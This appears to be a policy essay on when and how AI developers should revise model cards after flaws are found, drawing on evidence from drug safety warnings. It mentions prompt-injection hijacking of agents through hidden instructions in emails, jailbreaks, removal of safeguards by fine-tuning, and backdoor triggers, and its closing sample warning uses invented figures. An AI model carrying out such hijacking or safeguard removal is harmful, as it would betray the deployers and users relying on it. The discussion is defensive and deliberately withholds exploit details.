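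Direct letters do not always work either. De Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, reviewed 60 publications about 31 letters to European health professionals. The letters had a high impact on only 30 of 103 outcomes, meaning that at least three-quarters of the analyses of each of those outcomes found the intended effect. Letters about more serious risks did no better than the rest.

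Doctors can also understand a warning without acting on it. De Vries and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors knew the risks of taking valproate, an epilepsy drug, during pregnancy. In a separate study, the same researchers found that the measures had only a limited effect on prescribing. Similarly, if deployers correctly described a model's weakness in a survey, that would be poor evidence that they had done anything about it.

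There is less evidence on health, because Weatherburn and colleagues could reanalyse only seven health outcomes. The harms that regulators wanted to reduce, such as heart attacks among people taking certain anti-inflammatory drugs, fell by an average of 10%. Unintended harms rose by 7%. These included abortions, after a 1995 warning about blood clots led some women to stop taking the contraceptive pill. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not give the net effect, because they concern different events with different frequencies. Weatherburn and colleagues rated most of the studies as having a high risk of bias because the studies could not separate the effects of the warnings from those of other events.

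### New patients and existing patients

The FDA's 2020 boxed warning about the psychiatric effects of montelukast mainly discouraged doctors from starting new patients on it. For *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (2026), Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues analysed insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022, covering at least about 600,000 American asthma patients each month. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who were not taking montelukast started it each month. The rate fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, immediately after the warning and remained lower.

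The share of patients taking montelukast did not fall immediately after the warning. It declined slowly, from 160 per 1,000 at the start of the study to about 152 at the end, a drop of 5%. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that some patients and doctors were unaware of the warning, while others saw no reason to stop a drug that caused no obvious problems. Many patients had also been prescribed montelukast because other treatments had failed.

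FDA announced the warning in March 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic began disrupting medical care. Shanmugam and colleagues found that use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines continued to rise, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Many of the comparison patients were taking injections for severe asthma, and they may have kept seeing their doctors when people with milder symptoms did not.

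The difference between new and existing patients probably applies to AI models too. Someone choosing a model can easily pick another, while a company already running one may have to rebuild and retest its product to switch. A revised model card may therefore deter new deployers from using a risky model more than it changes what existing deployers do. A developer that judged the warning by new downloads alone would overestimate its effect.

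### When patients switch to something else

German regulators and drug companies sent doctors three letters about fluoroquinolone antibiotics, and two of them preceded clear changes in prescribing. *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour* (Georgi, Tesch and colleagues, 2020) examined 184,134 first prescriptions for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis in Saxony.

| Letter | Main content | What happened to prescribing for pneumonia |
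|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Moxifloxacin can cause severe liver and skin reactions; no restriction on use | Moxifloxacin's share fell from 28.8% to 12.6% |
| January 2009 | Use moxifloxacin for pneumonia only if no other antibiotic is suitable | No further change detected |
| September 2012 | The same restriction for levofloxacin | Levofloxacin's share fell from 16.9% to 11.6% |

The study compared 2006–07 with 2009–10, so the large fall includes any effect of the 2009 letter and of the European Medicines Agency's July 2008 announcement of the restriction on moxifloxacin. This makes it harder to conclude that the 2008 letter worked without a specific instruction and that the 2009 letter failed despite having one. However, the statistical analysis did place the change in early 2008, and Georgi and colleagues think the second letter came too soon after the first to have much additional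 effect.

Many doctors switched to a closely related drug. As moxifloxacin's share of pneumonia prescriptions fell, levofloxacin's rose from 10.7% to 16.2%. Four years later, levofloxacin needed a similar warning. The share for cefuroxime, another antibiotic, more than doubled, although the guidelines listed it only as an alternative to the preferred drugs. In the British studies, prescribing of substitute drugs also rose after a warning, by an average of 28%.

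Deployers who abandon a risky model could also switch to a worse one. Georgi and colleagues recommend that every safety warning include information about alternatives. A developer could name a corrected version or a safer configuration, though it has little incentive to recommend a competitor's model.

### Varenicline and the cost of a mistaken warning

Varenicline helps people stop smoking. In November 2007, about 18 months after approving it, FDA announced that it had received reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among users. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. In 2016 a large randomised trial found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

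*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) measured how use of these treatments changed after the advisory. Over the following year, quarterly varenicline prescriptions in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38.0%, from 109,308 to 67,761. In the health system for military veterans, the number of patients taking varenicline fell by 68.7%, while the number using nicotine replacement rose by 32.1%.

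The veterans' health system had added its own warnings and required doctors to assess patients' suicide risk before prescribing the drug. It had also faced a hostile congressional hearing. Desai and colleagues think the extra measures explain the larger fall there, although the study could not separate their effects from the effects of the FDA's advisory.

The study also estimated the possible harm to veterans. If use had stayed at its 2008 level until 2016, another 411,712 patients would have taken varenicline. The study assumed that 4.99% of them would have quit smoking as a result, which implies 20,544 more quitters and potentially 454 fewer deaths. However, it counted patients again in each quarter they took the drug, so the 411,712 may include some people more than once. The death estimate also relies on data from other groups of smokers. These limitations make the size of the effect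 uncertain, but its direction is more credible because varenicline is more effective than nicotine replacement.

The FDA could not have known in 2008 what the trial would find, and waiting eight years to warn people would have been hard to defend if the reports had turned out to be right. AI developers can more often avoid choosing between warning early and waiting for confirmation, because flaws in a model can usually be confirmed faster.

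### The dispute over antidepressants

FDA's warnings about antidepressants for young people are the best-known case in which critics think a warning did more harm than good. FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents and found that about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The agency issued an advisory in 2003 and ordered a boxed warning in 2004, which appeared on labels in 2005. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

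The warning was intended to make doctors monitor young patients more closely, but treatment also fell. Desai and colleagues cite figures showing that antidepressant prescriptions for children and adolescents dropped from 4.1 million in 2002–03 to 2.8 million in 2006–07. Untreated depression can lead to suicide, so the warning could have increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Several of these found that depression visits, diagnoses and treatment fell after the warnings, and some also found that drug poisonings and suicides rose. Only one study had tested whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. According to the HMP Global Learning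 Network, Soumerai concluded that continuing the warnings may do more harm than good.

Critics had already challenged some of the main studies behind this conclusion. In 2014 Lu and colleagues, a team that included Soumerai, reported that antidepressant use among adolescents had fallen by about 31% relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs had risen by about 22% and suicides had not changed. Barber, Azrael and Miller objected that these poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no such increase. Lu and colleagues had chosen the measure because insurance records often do not state whether an injury was self-inflicted, and earlier research had found that most such poisonings were suicide attempts.

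A 2020 study by many of the same researchers estimated that the warnings might have led to almost 6,000 additional suicides. This estimate depends on an assumption about how the youth suicide rate would have changed without the warnings. The rate had been falling before they were issued, and projecting that decline forward for years makes any later rise look larger. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry argued in the same year that randomised trials supported the warning, while the evidence that it had caused harm was much weaker. Soumerai and colleagues considered other explanations, but reported that the timing of these did not match the changes in suicide and treatment.

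British evidence also counts against a large effect on suicide. In 2003 the UK regulator advised against most of the newer antidepressants for people under 18, and prescribing fell sharply. Wheeler and colleagues (2008) found no sign that suicidal behaviour had increased in that age group.

The fall in treatment is well established, and it is a serious harm to young people whom the drugs would have helped. The claim that the warnings caused thousands of deaths is much less certain. There is also little evidence that the warnings led to closer monitoring, which was their stated purpose.

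Antidepressants still carried the boxed warning in December 2025, when Bindel and Seifert searched FDA's label database, as reported in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (2026). The argument continued in October 2026, when Dawson and Pies wrote in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the evidence pointed to a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicide among younger people. They also criticised the US health secretary for telling Congress that the boxed warning covered homicidal behaviour, which it does not.

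In the same month, the MHRA (2026) announced stronger safety information for patients taking antidepressants. *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies may hand out a card about the risk before it becomes more widely available in medicine packs. Informing patients who already take the drug might improve monitoring without discouraging treatment as much, but regulators will need to measure both effects.

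AI developers face a milder version of this problem. If a model card describes a model only as unsafe for medical questions, a clinic may stop using a useful tool when having a nurse check the answers would have been enough.

### Features of the more effective warnings

Fairly good evidence supports sending warnings directly. Regulators tend to send letters about more drastic measures, which could explain some of the letters' advantage over bulletins in the British studies. But when Weatherburn and colleagues compared only warnings that changed or restricted a drug's use, prescribing still fell by 42% after letters and 17% after bulletins. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the true difference could be much smaller. The security experiments with direct emails also support direct delivery, which makes the finding more likely to hold for deployers a developer can contact.

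The evidence for specific instructions is weaker. Morrow and colleagues found a fall of 11.1% after warnings with explicit prescribing advice and 4.0% after warnings without it, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.12). Dusetzina found that specific and repeated messages worked better, although doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. Developers can add an instruction with almost no effort, so it is worth including even if the benefit is small.

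People seem more likely to respond quickly to a warning when they have an alternative. Dusetzina found that use of a drug fell faster when doctors had something else to prescribe, and German doctors already had several other antibiotics when they received the moxifloxacin letter. Deployers often have many models to choose from, but each switch may require new prompts, tests and contracts. Changing a setting in their existing system is probably a better alternative than switching models.

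Prescription rules and insurance coverage can change prescribing much more than warnings do. *A systematic review of regulatory and educational interventions to reduce the burden* reports that ending insurance payments for sleeping pills or tightening the rules for prescribing them reduced their use by up to 85%. Only two of the studies it covers checked whether patients had switched to other drugs that doctors advised against, and both found that they had.

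Health may not measurably improve even when doctors almost stop prescribing a drug. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, studied two anaemia drugs that can cause blood clots and early death in cancer patients. Among American veterans with anaemia caused by chemotherapy, use of one drug fell from 22% in 2005 to 1% by 2012, and use of the other fell from 11% to 1%. The decline began before the FDA's boxed warning in 2007 and continued after it. From 2010, an FDA risk programme also required doctors to obtain patients' consent. Rates of clots and deaths did not fall, but cancer itself causes many of both, which may have hidden a benefit.

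Doctors also have reasons to respond that most deployers lack. A doctor who ignores a warning may face a malpractice claim or a complaint to their licensing body, and a pharmacist may question the prescription. Deployers face comparable pressure only in some regulated industries or when their contracts require it. A new paragraph in a model card would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the 6% fall in prescribing.

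### Alert fatigue

People who see too many warnings start to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Bindel and Seifert counted 626 drugs with boxed warnings and cite evidence that doctors often do not follow these warnings. Prescribing software adds many more alerts, for example when a new drug might interact with one the patient already takes. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

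Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides in a sample to be appropriate. A doctor may already know about an interaction and have decided that the benefit is worth the risk. But if half of the overrides are correct, doctors learn that they can usually ignore the software and may then miss an alert that matters.

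These rates come from alerts that interrupt doctors as they write prescriptions, so they do not predict how many deployers would ignore an edited model card. They are more relevant to the download messages and automatic scanners that could carry warnings about models. Nearly every language model can be jailbroken or invent facts, so alerts about these weaknesses would appear for almost every download. Platforms should reserve alerts for hazards that distinguish one model from others or that require a particular action, and leave limitations common to most models in the card.

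## Deciding when to revise a disclosure and what it should say

Developers should correct a model card whenever they learn that it is wrong about a risk or leaves out something deployers need to know. They need stronger evidence before they issue a prominent warning, email known users or remove a model, because a mistake then does deployers more harm.

### Reasons to revise, and the cost to developers

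The best reason to revise a card is that deployers who know about a risk can often reduce it by adding a filter, restricting what an agent may do or choosing another model. Even a short statement may help. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) note in the NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that ruling out a use can make people less likely to use a model that way by accident.

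An outdated card can also mislead careful readers. Suppose a card gives a refusal rate of 95% for harmful requests, and a new jailbreak cuts the rate to 30%. A deployer who trusted the first figure may have decided not to add a filter. The same deployer might have run its own test if the card had given no figure, so developers who publish specific results have more reason to keep them current.

Dated revisions also let outsiders check what a developer knew and when. McGregor and colleagues published a comparison of OLMo's card before and after the DEF CON trial, showing every change. A customer can use a record like that to see how long a developer took to act on a report.

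A company's lawyers may object to revisions for the same reason. A dated warning is evidence that the developer knew about a danger, and someone who is injured may argue that the developer should have acted sooner. But staying silent offers little protection, because the original flaw report and the staff's emails would show the same knowledge. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that an inaccurate card also creates legal risks. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or should have given a warning, but courts can still admit the evidence for other purposes.

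Revising cards could heavily burden small or unpaid developers, mainly because judging whether a report is sound may take days. One solution is to expect more of developers whose models are widely used. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked the models on Hugging Face by downloads and sampled every 100,000th. Of the 16 sampled models with cards, one had about 149 million downloads and no other had more than 102 downloads. Requiring revisions only for models with at least 10,000 downloads would therefore spare nearly every hobbyist, although downloads are only a rough guide to use. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier.

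Some popular models will still belong to one unpaid person. That person could link to an outside finding and say that nobody has checked it, or say that the model is no longer maintained. Deployers would then at least know not to rely on the old model card.

### Estimating whether a warning is worthwhile

The expected value of a warning is roughly:

net benefit = (N × r × a × h) − (M + S + C)

N is the number of affected deployments, r is the share the warning reaches, and a is the share of those whose deployers act because of the warning and would not have acted otherwise. h is the average harm each action prevents, allowing for safeguards that only partly work. M is the harm from any misuse the warning makes easier, S is the cost of needless switching to other models, and C is the cost of investigating the flaw and publishing the warning.

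Suppose hidden text in an email can hijack agents that run on a certain model. All figures here are illustrative. Each deployment has a 2% chance over the next year of a hijack that costs $50,000, and the recommended safeguard would prevent half of these hijacks, so h is 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.5 = $500. Publishing the warning helps attackers slightly, raising each deployment's chance of a hijack by one in 50,000, which costs $1 per deployment on average. For every ten deployers who add the safeguard, one other switches models needlessly at a cost of $1,000.

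| Illustrative input or result | Edited card only | Edited card and direct notice |
|---|---|---|
| Affected deployments (N) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reached (r) | 5% | 50% |
| Share of those that act because of the warning (a) | 10% | 10% |
| Harm each action prevents (h) | $500 | $500 |
| Total harm prevented | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Added misuse (M) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Needless switching (S) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
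| Investigation and publication (C) | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Net benefit | $1,000 | $32,000 |

The direct notice is worth far more than the edited card because it reaches ten times as many deployers. With these inputs, it would break even if it reached only 10% of them. If the warning had no effect on deployers, the edited card would lose $1,000 in staff time, plus the cost of any help it gave attackers.

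The estimate of added misuse is the input most likely to reverse the answer. Only 100 deployers act on the direct notice, but all 2,000 face any extra attacks it prompts. The notice would do more harm than good if publishing it raised each deployment's chance of being hijacked from 2% to just over 2.03%.

A simpler test leaves out S and C. Let p be the chance of a hijack without the warning, q the increase that the warning causes, e the share of hijacks that the safeguard prevents, and L the loss from each hijack. The warning prevents harm of N × r × a × p × e × L and adds about N × q × L. N and L appear in both, so they cancel, and the warning reduces harm overall only if:

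q / p < r × a × e

The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%, for the direct notice and 0.25% for the edited card. A warning that few people act on is therefore justified only if it barely helps attackers. This is easy to achieve when attackers already know about the flaw, or when the warning describes the danger without explaining the attack.

The table also leaves out people who have not yet deployed the model. Suppose 1,000 new deployments start over the next year, 10% of the deployers read the card first, and 20% of those readers add the safeguard because of it. The edited card would then prevent another $10,000 of harm, twice what it prevents among existing deployers. New deployers are probably more likely to act than existing ones, judging by the response to the montelukast warning.

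### Risks that deployers cannot reduce

The formula assumes that deployers want to prevent the harm. Someone who runs a model to write scams already wants what the warning describes, so a is zero for that person. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues explain that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run without knowing how to modify a model. A warning on the original card would not stop the team or those users.

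Deployers can reduce some risks that involve an attacker. In a hijacking, for example, the deployer is a victim of an outside attacker and can reduce the risk by restricting the agent's permissions. A warning can help whenever the person running the model wants to avoid the harm.

Warnings about deliberate misuse are most useful to people who can block the harm elsewhere. A bank can prepare its staff for calls that use cloned voices, and a company that makes DNA to order can check its customers' orders. Developers and evaluators can privately give these defenders more technical detail than would be safe on a public model card.

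The card should still describe the misuse risk, because auditors and new deployers read it too, and it should compare the model with tools that are already available. If a model can only do what other models already do cheaply, Tse and colleagues consider the added risk of releasing it minimal. Without this comparison, the card may make an ordinary model look unusually dangerous.

### Matching the response to the evidence

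Developers can use four levels of response to limit alert fatigue and help keep cards short. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers and are harder to keep current.

| Response | When to use it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated correction in the card | A statement is wrong or incomplete, but few deployers need to act quickly | A clear error, or a result that the developer has reproduced on the stated version |
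| Prominent warning at the top of the card | A flaw could cause serious harm in a use the card supports, and deployers can reduce the risk | Repeated tests that show how often the flaw appears and under what conditions, preferably with another model for comparison |
| Direct notice to known deployers | The flaw meets the conditions for a prominent warning, and deployers may suffer harm before they next visit the page | The same tests, plus a remedy that somebody has tried; early evidence is enough if attacks have begun |
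| Removal of the model's files | New downloads would probably lead to severe harm that deployers cannot or will not prevent | Confirmation by an independent evaluator, and good reason to think that removal would reduce access |

A revision needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A developer can reverse a mistaken correction in minutes, but a deployer who abandons a good model after a mistaken warning may spend months rebuilding a product.

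Developers should rerun the tests in a flaw report before they issue a warning. In the DEF CON trial, spot checks found several reports in which the data did not support the argument. A single failure is usually too little evidence, but it may be enough if it reveals a backdoor or private information the model memorised, because one such case would show that the model card is wrong.

Warnings should describe what the model does instead of only calling its output harmful. McGregor and colleagues found that harmfulness sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, and that some content is illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. With a specific description, a deployer can judge whether the behavior is a problem for its own users and under local law.

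Developers can also issue a provisional notice when an early finding is serious. It should state that the investigation is continuing and give a date for the next update. Without that date, the notice could stay on the model card for years after the developer stopped investigating. If a later test shows that the model doesn't have the problem, the developer should remove the notice and record the reason in the changelog.

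Evidence about misuse will often be indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at abuse of comparable closed services and monitoring modified models posted publicly. Such evidence can justify further tests or a private notice to defenders, but it would rarely justify removing a model, because abuse of one model does not show that another is equally useful to criminals.

A developer who removes a model should delete the weight files but keep the model card online, with the warning at the top. Deleting the whole repository would also delete the card, and deployers with saved copies of the model would have nowhere to look for an explanation. Engineers whose programs can no longer download the files will have a reason to visit the page, where they will learn why the model was removed.

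These levels are for decisions that the law leaves to developers. A developer with a legal duty to update its documents or report incidents must also meet the legal deadline.

### Describing a flaw without explaining how to exploit it

Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. The delay works because many customers can install the patch before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. A delay protects users of open weights less, because old copies remain in use. McGregor and colleagues recognise that disclosure informs both the people who build on a model and those who want to attack it, and they leave open what developers should disclose and when.

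Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend careful judgement about information that helps both groups, but do not specify which details to leave out. In most cases, deployers need to know:

- which version has the flaw
- which uses it affects
- how often it appears in tests
- what they can do about it

Deployers do not normally need the exact prompts, the text that triggers the flaw, the data used to fine-tune away a safeguard, or a program that carries out the attack. In the hijacking example, "instructions hidden in an email can make the agent send messages" is enough for a deployer to require human approval. The wording of those instructions would mainly help attackers.

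The safety card template by Chae and colleagues is less cautious in one place. Its section on jailbreaks calls for the most effective category of bypass, which is reasonable, but its section on the risks of open weights calls for the most effective method of removing safeguards and the effort required. Reporting the effort is useful because it shows how little protection the safeguards give, but the method should stay off the card unless it is already widely known.

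If a disclosure leaves out details, deployers cannot easily check whether their precautions work. The developer could offer them a harmless test. For a hijacking flaw, the test could try to make an agent send a marked message to the deployer's own address, which would reveal the weakness without stealing anything. Attackers could still adapt a public test, so the developer may prefer to give it only to cloud companies and deployers it can identify.

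Secrecy is also less valuable when attackers can find the same method themselves. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself could write, was enough to undo a model's safety training. Keeping that method off the model card would protect very few people. Secrecy is more valuable for a newly discovered backdoor trigger, which may be almost impossible to guess.

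When the attack is not yet public, the developer should privately warn the cloud companies that host the model before revising the card. These companies can protect many customers at once, and a private warning is less likely to inform attackers. The developer should also ask the person who reported the flaw whether they have published it or soon will. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports consider this information critical for setting priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems they compared collect it.

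Collections of unpublished flaws need protection too, since an attacker who broke into one could learn about weaknesses in many models at once. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing the reports that pass through it.

### When the developer is unwilling or gone

If a developer rejects sound evidence or has stopped answering messages, somebody else has to issue the warning. The main candidates are the platform that hosts the model, an independent registry of flaws, and a regulator.

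The platform is best placed to display the warning because it controls the model's page. Hugging Face could add a notice even if the repository's owner never logged in again. Chae and colleagues would go further and let platforms delist, restrict or remove models that are repeatedly linked to documented misuse. But Hugging Face may lack the expertise to judge a dispute about medical advice or biological weapons, and it has a commercial interest in keeping popular developers on the site. It also cannot put a notice on copies hosted elsewhere.

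An independent registry could judge the evidence with less of a conflict of interest. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, eight accept reports about any company's AI, and six of those eight provide for public disclosure. Among them, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, accepts only vulnerabilities, while the AI Incident Database also accepts hazards and incidents. A registry can publish a warning without the developer's consent, but it can't edit the model's page, and few deployers are likely to check the registry.

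A regulator could compel a developer within its jurisdiction to act. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the US government collect and evaluate evidence about open models and be ready to act on it. It suggested compulsory audits and disclosures where appropriate, and possible restrictions on access if the risks grew. NTIA found too little evidence at the time to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Regulators would be slow to deal with thousands of ordinary flaws, though, and would struggle to enforce orders against anonymous accounts or foreign companies. Deployers may also suspect political motives when a government criticises a rival country's model.

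Ideally, a registry would judge the evidence, the platform would display the result, and a regulator would step in only for severe risks or when a platform refused to cooperate. If a developer did not answer a well-supported report within 30 days, or within a few days if attacks had begun, the platform would add a dated notice that named the registry and linked to its findings. The notice would appear beside the developer's model card without changing its text, and the developer could reply or appeal.

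The notice should not depend on the model already having a model card, since about a third of the models on Hugging Face still had none when Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted them in December 2025.

Developers could also plan for the day they stop maintaining a model, for example by naming someone who may edit the card after they leave. The NIST draft has an optional field for a maintainer. It also recommends that developers who plan to support a model explain when that support will end. It does not recommend that developers who expect to provide no support disclose this, although they have the most reason to.

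### What the card templates leave out

Chae and colleagues and Amironesei and Dunietz both provide templates that developers could use for a revised warning, but neither has everything it needs.

| Part of a revised warning | Chae and colleagues | Amironesei and Dunietz |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Included, and the card applies only to that release | Recommended for models available to outsiders |
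| Version and date of the card | Version, release date, last update and next review | Version required; date of last update advised if the card covers events after release |
| New evidence of risk | Test method, number of tests and date | Risk analysis recommended once somebody has publicly traced harm to the model or a similar one |
| Advice to deployers | A space for recommendations | Measures already taken may appear in the risk analysis |
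| List of changes to the card | No | No; an optional log covers changes to the model |
| Safety contact | Included | General contact recommended for models available to outsiders |

Chae and colleagues designed their template specifically for open-weight models. It covers how others can remove a model's safeguards and which older models influenced that model. However, its opening statement limits the template to the model's properties "at release time", so a developer could reasonably leave out everything learned later. The fields for the last update and next review suggest that Chae and colleagues expect revisions, but a reader would have to compare two versions of the card to see what had changed.

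Their advice on derivatives is better suited to later warnings. They say the maker of a derivative may refer to the original safety card but should not copy it word for word, and should run new tests after significant changes. Readers who follow a link to the original card will see its current text, whereas a copy may be out of date.

The NIST draft, published in July 2026, is meant to become the basis of a voluntary international standard. It allows for new versions of a card when the model has not changed, such as to correct an error or add information. But it calls on developers only to ensure that documentation is available for the most recent version of a model. A developer that had released version 3 could therefore neglect the card for version 2, even if most deployers were still running version 2.

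The draft also calls for a risk analysis too late for many flaws. It does so when somebody has publicly documented a negative impact and traced it to the model or a similar one, so a laboratory finding might not prompt an analysis until the flaw has hurt someone. The draft only recommends the analysis for models, but requires one for datasets given the same kind of evidence.

A short section for findings made after release could fix both templates. It would give the date of each finding, the evidence, the advice to deployers and any change to the earlier text. Adding the section only when there is a finding to report would keep most cards short.

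### A sample warning

The model, the company and the test results in this example are invented. The original card for Example-7B contains this warning:

> Example-7B may behave unexpectedly when used with external tools. Users should exercise caution.

A deployer cannot tell from this what might go wrong or what caution would involve. After tests confirm that attackers can hijack agents running on the model, the developer adds a warning at the top of the card:

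| Part of the warning | Revised text |
|---|---|
| Heading | Hidden instructions in emails and web pages can take control of agents |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Version affected | Example-7B v1.2. Example Lab has not tested derivatives. Treat them as affected until someone tests them. |
| Uses affected | Agents that read outside text and can also send messages, run code or change files. This finding does not concern chat without tools. |
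| Evidence | In November 2026, hidden instructions succeeded in 210 of 500 simulated tasks (42%). An outside team repeated the test and got 39%. The same test succeeded 6% of the time on a comparable model. Example Lab knows of no real attacks. |
| Action | Remove any permissions the agent does not need. Require a person to approve each message, command and file change. These steps reduce the risk but do not remove it. |
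| Testing | Deployers can ask safety@example.com for a harmless test. |
| Next review | 5 March 2027, or sooner if attacks begin |
| Changelog | Card version 1.1, 5 December 2026: added this warning and withdrew the statement that v1.2 is suitable for unsupervised agents. Card version 1.0, 12 August 2026: first published. |

The comparison with another model shows that this is more than a weakness all models share, so it justifies a prominent warning. A company that only runs a chatbot can see from the section on uses that it does not need to switch. The changelog matters most to deployers who built an unsupervised agent because of the August card, since they can see that the developer has withdrawn the statement they relied on.
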